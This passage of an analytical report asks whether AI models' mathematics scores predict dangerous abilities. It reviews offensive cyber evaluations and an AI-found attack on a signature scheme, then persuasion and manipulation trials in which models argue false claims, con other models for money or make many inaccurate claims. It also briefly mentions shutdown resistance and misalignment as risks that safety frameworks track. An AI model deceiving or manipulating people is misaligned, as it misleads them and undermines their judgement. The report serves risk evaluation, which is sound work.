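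Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment. The same factors could explain some of the acceleration at Anthropic.

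Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI models helping to build their successors were a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

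Google DeepMind's October figures fit Erdil's forecast better, while METR's findings at Anthropic fit Patel's better. Neither isolates the contribution of mathematical ability. Both companies' agents had also trained extensively on code, so faster AI research at Anthropic would not by itself show that mathematical skill had carried over to that work.

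## Mathematics and offensive cyber ability

Evaluators measure offensive cyber ability partly with self-contained exercises that, like most mathematics benchmark problems, have one checkable answer. They also use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. Scores on both have risen quickly, and so have mathematics scores. But in spring 2026 a model with a mediocre olympiad result got further into a simulated company network than a model with a nearly perfect one. Codebreaking differs from other kinds of hacking because the dangerous skill is itself mathematical.

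### How fast cyber time horizons are growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates models' time horizons from exercises in skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, that it completes 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed experts on over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

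In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

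AISI also could not measure the size of the jump well, because the exercises were too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI uses the limit mainly to keep scores low enough to measure. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

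Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made its own estimate of how quickly AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling, with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also used METR's results to calculate a comparable figure for software engineering.

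| Ability | Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber | AISI, February 2026 (since late 2024) | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research (since 2019) | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research (since 2024) | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Software | METR's results (since late 2024) | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

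Hacking has improved at about the same pace as software engineering, or slightly more slowly. METR's 2025 estimate for contest mathematics was faster, at one doubling every three months. Hacking's pace thus seems closer to that of software than to that of mathematics, but this is weak evidence about what drives hacking ability, because the estimates cover different periods and almost every AI ability was rising.

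The horizons themselves are less certain than the growth rates. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take experts about three hours. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes eight months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and estimated a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes in eight months, a tenth of what Lyptus found. Much of this difference probably comes from the test set-up, because Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task.

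### Four models in spring 2026

Four models available in April 2026 provide a small natural experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists their scores on the 2026 USAMO and on several agentic tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for three of the four on the cyber range The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

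| Model | USAMO 2026 | SWE-bench Pro (software) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | Average steps on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.6% | 77.8% | 82% | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 57.7% | 75.1% | Fewer than Opus 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 54.2% | 68.5% | No result |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.3% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 16 |

A higher mathematics score does not always mean better hacking. GPT-5.4 scored 53 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the olympiad but completed fewer steps on the range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 were only 2.4 points apart in mathematics but at least six steps apart on the range.

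These results are too few to show that mathematical and hacking ability are unrelated. The rank correlation between the olympiad and the range is 0.5 for the three models with both results, and random rankings of three models would give 0.5 or more half the time. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro would give a correlation between 0 and 0.4, depending on where it ranked. Even if all four models had ranked in the same order on both tests, this would happen by chance once in 24 times.

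The olympiad scores are reliable enough for this argument. The contest took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. Three AI models judged each of its proofs, and the lowest score counted. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. To check its method, Anthropic also scored Opus 4.6 and got 42.3%, close to the 47.0% published by MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests. Opus 4.6 comes last of the four with either figure.

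The range results are less precise. AISI averaged ten attempts per model, and the token budget made a large difference. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Its narrow win over GPT-5.4 could be luck, but even a tie would be hard to explain if mathematics scores closely predicted hacking ability. AISI also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one in Anthropic's table, so Mythos Preview's lead was probably larger than six steps.

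Software scores would not have predicted the result any better. The four models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench as on the olympiad, with Opus 4.6 last. Opus 4.6 also scored below GPT-5.4 on OSWorld, by 72.7% to 75.0%. The Terminal-Bench order is uncertain because OpenAI used its own specialised software for GPT-5.4's score. When Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 under the standard limits, the model scored 68.3%, just below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The range results therefore conflicted with several popular tests, not only with the mathematical one.

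Two other tests in Anthropic's table do rank the three models in the same order as the range. GraphWalks asks a model to trace paths through a very large network of links that fills its input. On the longest inputs, Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Opus 4.6 38.7% and GPT-5.4 21.4%. The order was the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, when models could search the web and run code (64.7%, 53.1% and 52.1%). A long intrusion also requires a model to keep track of a lot of information, so GraphWalks may measure a skill that matters on the range. However, any test that puts Mythos Preview first has an even chance of ordering the other two correctly, so a match found after seeing the results is weak evidence.

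Epoch AI confirmed Mythos Preview's lead with a broader measure, a cyber version of its capabilities index. In the June 2026 edition, which combined about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had argued that the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI attributes this view to some early comparisons that used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and others that relied on benchmarks both models had nearly saturated.

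### Finding flaws

A hacker without a ready-made way into a system has to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack, and often move through a whole network. These tasks require different skills, and the evidence for a link with mathematical ability is different for each.

Finding a flaw in a program is like looking for a counterexample to a conjecture. The programmer assumes that the program behaves safely on every input, and the hacker needs one input that makes it behave unsafely. The code stays the same while the model studies it, and a crash can confirm a suspected flaw.

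Models could find software flaws before they could do olympiad mathematics well. Opus 4.6 scored only 42.3% on the USAMO, but it discovered crashes in Firefox 147 that Anthropic used to build one of its tests. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

After Mythos Preview's release, the number of newly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so the extra searching could explain much of the rise.

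The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provide a rough check on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. It found one minor flaw in their code, which other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

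### Building exploits

Progress was much clearer in building exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Opus 4.6 had built working exploits for the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the task into a test of 250 attempts per model, without some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

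An exploit is like a proof in that each step has to make the next one possible and a single gap ruins the result. Writing an exploit also takes detailed knowledge of how real software behaves and a lot of trial and error, as software engineering does. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview can't show whether mathematical or software engineering ability matters more, because Mythos Preview scored higher on both USAMO (97.6% against 42.3%) and SWE-bench Pro (77.8% against 53.4%).

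GPT-5.4 would be a better test because its olympiad score was close to Mythos Preview's, but its software score was only about four points above Opus 4.6's. If GPT-5.4 built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview on the same Firefox test, mathematical reasoning would seem to be the important factor. If it did about as badly as Opus 4.6, software skill would be the more likely explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better on the same test after Anthropic removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the most promising flaws but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone. Solving hard mathematics problems also involves giving up on promising ideas that aren't working, but a final score on a mathematics or cyber test reflects many other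 skills too.

Raw scores on exploit tests, like raw mathematics scores, need careful interpretation. ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its 898 real flaws permit the kind of attack that earns a point. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score and counts a raw score of 39% as 60%. Wrong answer keys in FrontierMath had a similar effect.

### Carrying out a long intrusion

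Of the offensive cyber tasks, attacking a whole network is the least like a mathematics problem. The model starts with little information about the network, its actions change the situation, and a careless action could alert a real company's defenders. The work is more like the long computer tasks that METR uses, or like running a company's IT systems.

Skill at short cyber exercises doesn't guarantee success at multi-step attacks. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, which include cryptography. But GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average in a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on what appears to be the same simulation. Kimi K3, another open model, averaged 17, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Later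 steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 22 takes more than twice as much work as reaching step 11.

A small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long task. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and errors were independent, a model would need to get 96.3% of steps right to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60%. A mathematics score that was already 97.6% had almost no room to reflect an improvement like this.

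Each version made only ten attempts, so the rise from three to six could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version failed every time. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

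### The Zero Energy range

Both of those ranges were small networks with weak security and a route in that AISI had planted for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder one, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI spent five months on it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Only OpenAI's models have taken the test so far:

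| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are too many to be a fluke, though the true success rate could be as low as 74%. Besides using existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

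The test was still easier than attacking a well-run company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests now need people defending the network, because simpler settings have become too easy for the models. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

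GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at more than one kind of hacking, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks from planning to recovery from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On FrontierCyber, which involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

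GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics and was good at hacking, as someone who believes in a general factor would expect. But it was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at using a desktop computer, so its success on Zero Energy can't be credited to mathematics in particular. Comparing it with Claude Fable 5.1, which is stronger in software but weaker in mathematics, would be more informative. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

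### Codebreaking

In cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, mathematical skill is itself the dangerous capability rather than a proxy for it. Modern encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who finds a faster method can weaken a scheme without breaking into any network, and programs that use the scheme become less secure even if they have no bugs.

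One example is HAWK, a method of producing digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers intended it to resist future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that, after experts had studied HAWK for two years, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

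Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and a scheme with b bits of strength takes about 2ᵇ operations to break. An attack that halved a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. An attack can therefore be a major mathematical advance and still be too slow to use, if enough bits remain.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no systems at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Expert review is meant to find such weaknesses before people rely on a scheme, and here the model made that review more effective. The same skill would be far more dangerous if someone applied it to a widely used scheme and kept the result secret. A company can often fix a flaw in one program with an update, but replacing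 a broken signature scheme means changing every system that depends on it.

High mathematics scores are more relevant to cryptanalysis than to any other kind of hacking, but they don't fully measure the danger. An olympiad problem has a known solution that a strong student can find in a few hours, while a secure scheme has no known weakness and may have none. The attack on HAWK is also a single success, achieved with a researcher's help, so it doesn't give a success rate. It cost about 600 times the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over the Zero Energy network.

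Few attackers need to break encryption. Outside testers assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic on simulated networks with weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can exploit all of these without advanced mathematics.

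## Mathematics and persuasion

Researchers test how persuasive a model is by asking people for their views before and after a conversation with it and measuring the change. They can't mark an argument against an answer key, as they would a mathematics problem, because its success depends on the person reading it. The largest trials compared models by size, training and prompt rather than by mathematics score, so their evidence about mathematics is indirect.

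### Model size, training and prompts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political positions, using 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one of the positions, then rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A model's persuasive effect is the difference between its participants' average rating and a control group's.

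Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points, about 15% of the roughly 10.6 points by which current frontier models moved people. The gain was slightly larger (1.83 points) among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may be no trend in that group.

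Later training often affected persuasiveness more than model size did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points, so getting the same gain from scale would take about 160 times the computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. Cobbe and colleagues had used a verifier in much the same way to pick solutions to school mathematics problems. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, according to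 the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Overall, training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%.

The best of the eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

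The number of checkable claims the model made mattered most. It explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained themselves. But when models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

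The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, a persuader loses little by being wrong, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics gives no reward for a wrong answer. This difference is a reason to expect persuasive and mathematical skill to develop separately.

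### Newer models against human persuaders

More recent trials used stronger models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Some participants talked to models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and others to human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

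The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to about 55 words per reply and delayed by 92 seconds, they made about 12 claims and were just as persuasive as the coached debaters. The models' advantage therefore came mostly from how much they could write in the time available, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure.

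The unrestricted models also replied in under a second on average, so they can hardly have done the long reasoning they would do on an olympiad problem. These trials show that recent models are persuasive, but they probably don't show whether long reasoning makes models more persuasive.

GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on the 2026 USAMO, but Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in studies that included both. The researchers therefore chose Opus 4.6 for a fundraising experiment in which participants could keep or donate a £1 bonus. It raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

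Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The results are similar for a different set of models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models on 12,988 people in August 2025. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took the side it argued for, compared with a control group.

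| Persuader | College tuition for illegal immigrants | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

Grok 4 had the best results on short-answer mathematics contests when Epoch AI tested it in 2025, but in this trial it came last on one issue and third on the other. It did about as well as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The gap between Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about two standard errors on each issue, so it is probably real. The order of the models between them is less certain. Across this trial and a second one with newer models, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

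Chen and colleagues nevertheless attribute the models' success to gains in general capability, because an earlier study had found older models no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Their explanation could be right even if the best reasoner in each generation is not the best persuader, since persuasiveness could still rise from one generation to the next.

The clearest evidence for a link between mathematical ability and persuasion comes from an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between general capability and persuasive success, and says advanced reasoning models were significantly more effective. But its summary of the experiment gives no figure for the correlation, and general capability reflects many skills other than mathematics.

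### Nine tests of persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In its study of 10,101 people, how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded.

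Some forms of manipulation are too harmful to test on people, so researchers often use another AI model as the target. For *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1. When a test needed a target, it was usually GPT-4.1-mini.

The tests mostly disagreed about which models were persuasive. Seven different models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.25 for the eight that gave reliable results, and correcting for measurement error raised it only to 0.29. The tests also differed greatly in how closely they followed general capability:

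| Test | The model's task | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a piece of writing more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get another model to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
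| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince another model of a false statement | −0.57 |

Dementaviciute and colleagues classify the MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim tests as manipulation and the other five as rational persuasion. Scores on the five rational persuasion tests correlated moderately with each other. Scores on the three manipulation tests did not correlate with those five or with one another.

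### Refusals on the manipulation tests

More capable models were more likely to decline to spread falsehoods, so the figure of −0.57 does not show that they are worse at it. In False Claim, a model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the time, counting both open refusals and paragraphs that corrected the error instead of defending it. EXAONE 4.0.1 32B declined least often, at 12%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs.

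A model that is more persuasive when it argues for false claims can still rank lower if it argues for fewer of them. When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If it argued for 36% of the claims and all the other attempts failed, it would score about 33%. A model that argued for 88% of them and succeeded at the median rate would score about 55%.

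When the researchers counted only genuine attempts, more capable models scored higher on False Claim, and the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The more capable models therefore seem able to deceive but less willing to do so. But this correction may go too far, because a model that declines most requests may argue only for the more believable falsehoods, which would raise its success rate.

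Refusals also affected other tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and almost every round of MakeMePay. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, also refused almost every round of MakeMePay. Leaving out open refusals and empty replies raised the average agreement between the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34. Agreement was still low, partly because the researchers could not reliably detect indirect refusals on every test.

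Among the five frontier models, the average correlation between tests was 0.00, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. Among the ten smaller or older models, it was 0.35. Range restriction would explain some of this difference, since the weakest models ranked near the bottom on most tests. Refusals also add to the difference. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests, but among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

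### Models ranked by mathematics score

One study compared persuasion with mathematics directly, but the targets were AI models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to change each other's answers, and tested some of them with reasoning mode both on and off. On factual questions, the persuader argued for a wrong answer after the other model had given the right one, and on questions of opinion it tried to shift the other model's stance.

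The researchers then ranked the models by their scores on a mathematics benchmark. Models with lower scores were easier to persuade, but the persuader's own score made little difference, so mathematical ability predicted resistance to persuasion better than it predicted skill at persuading. This is not surprising on the factual questions, because a strong reasoner can check a false argument, while the persuader has to defend a conclusion that better reasoning would reject.

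Turning on a persuader's reasoning mode didn't reliably help either. When the persuader sent only its argument, success on the factual questions fell by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. When persuaders also sent their reasoning, success rose by an average of 21 points.

That looks like good evidence for the power of reasoning, until one sees what happened when Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text:

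| Text sent with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Reasoning had added 19.5 points, and padding added 16, about 82% as much. Repeating the conclusion worked better than reasoning. Content still mattered somewhat, since arguments with added text that didn't fit were less convincing than arguments with no added text.

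People would presumably not find random tokens convincing, so these results can't carry over directly to human targets. In the human trials, similarly, making more claims was more persuasive, even when many of the claims were inaccurate. But people were responding to what looked like information, not to length alone as the models were.

### Reading people and training for persuasion

Persuading someone also involves working out what they feel and want. *PerSo* (2026) tests how well models understand persuasive conversations, and compares three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with reasoning on and off. In the largest, reasoning raised accuracy at recognising emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%. But it lowered accuracy at recognising intentions in all three, most sharply in the middle one, where accuracy fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps when the evidence is subtle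 but adds needless complexity when a person's meaning is plain.

Developers can also train a model directly for persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The small model wrote messages to a second model, which then chose a stance. The reward depended on how far that stance had moved in the desired direction. After training, the small model was about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over when it wrote to other models.

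Before any such training, stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive than weaker ones, which supports a link between persuasiveness and general ability. But training can easily break that link. The trained model became more persuasive by practising persuasion, so its mathematics score would not have reflected the change.

### Competent argument and manipulation

Dementaviciute and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Neither is a mathematics benchmark, but their results limit what a mathematics score could predict. If mathematics has a correlation of a with the capability score, and a persuasion test has a correlation of b with it, then the correlation between mathematics and persuasion must lie within

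ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a is 0.8, the correlation between mathematics and Subjective Opinion would be between 0.46 and 0.98, so a model with a high mathematics score would tend to argue well on social and political issues. For MakeMePay, the range is −0.63 to 0.57, so the correlation could be positive or negative. For False Claim, it is −0.95 to 0.04, so a higher mathematics score would probably go with a lower deception score, largely because of refusals.

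Even for honest argument, mathematics scores may mostly indicate basic competence. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier human trial in which larger models wrote more persuasive political messages. Most of that advantage disappeared after researchers adjusted for simple things such as staying on topic. Any model that can solve olympiad problems can probably already stay on topic, so it would be unlikely to become much more persuasive as its mathematics score rose further.

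A mathematics score is hardly any use for predicting manipulation, because so much depends on whether the model is willing to try. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused to play. A model with the same mathematics score but different safety training might play every game, and nobody knows how many it would win.

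## When a mathematics score works as an early warning

An early warning has to come soon enough for people to act on it. It also has to catch most of the dangerous models without sounding so often that people ignore it. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and an alarm based on mathematics scores sounds for 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Then 40% of the alarms are correct. Only 2.5% of the 80 models that don't set off the alarm are dangerous, compared with 10% of all models, so the absence of an alarm is somewhat reassuring. But if developers skipped further tests on those 80, they would release two dangerous models.

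When dangerous models are rarer, a smaller share of alarms are correct. If 2 models in 100 were dangerous and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, the alarm would sound about 15 times, and only 11% of those alarms would be correct.

An alarm this good also needs a stronger correlation than most of those found between mathematics and other abilities. Suppose that both abilities are normally distributed across 100 models, that the 10 strongest in the dangerous ability count as dangerous, and that the alarm flags the 20 best at mathematics. It catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models if the correlation is about 0.8, and 7 if it is 0.7. At 0.28, the correlation among strong models in the earlier illustration of range restriction, it catches between 3 and 4. Choosing 20 models at random would catch 2 on average.

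### What the safety frameworks track

The alternative is to test for the dangerous ability itself, as the leading developers' safety frameworks mostly do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divide up the risks differently. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks, which OpenAI (2026) covers in a separate document on how it meets its legal obligations.

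| Framework | What it tracks | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Left to other company policies |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | No threshold |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | An exploratory threshold |
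| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | One of the four named risks |

None of the companies uses a mathematics score as a trigger, but two give general scores a supporting role. Google uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another full assessment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the pace of progress in "aggregate capabilities" doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one, and AI plausibly caused much of the increase. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

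The frameworks disagree most about persuasion. OpenAI argues that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, and handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz rejects this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and points out that the framework's first version had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Google has a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's new tests for this include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). A company without such tests can't use mathematics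 scores instead, because they hardly predict manipulation.

### The case for testing directly

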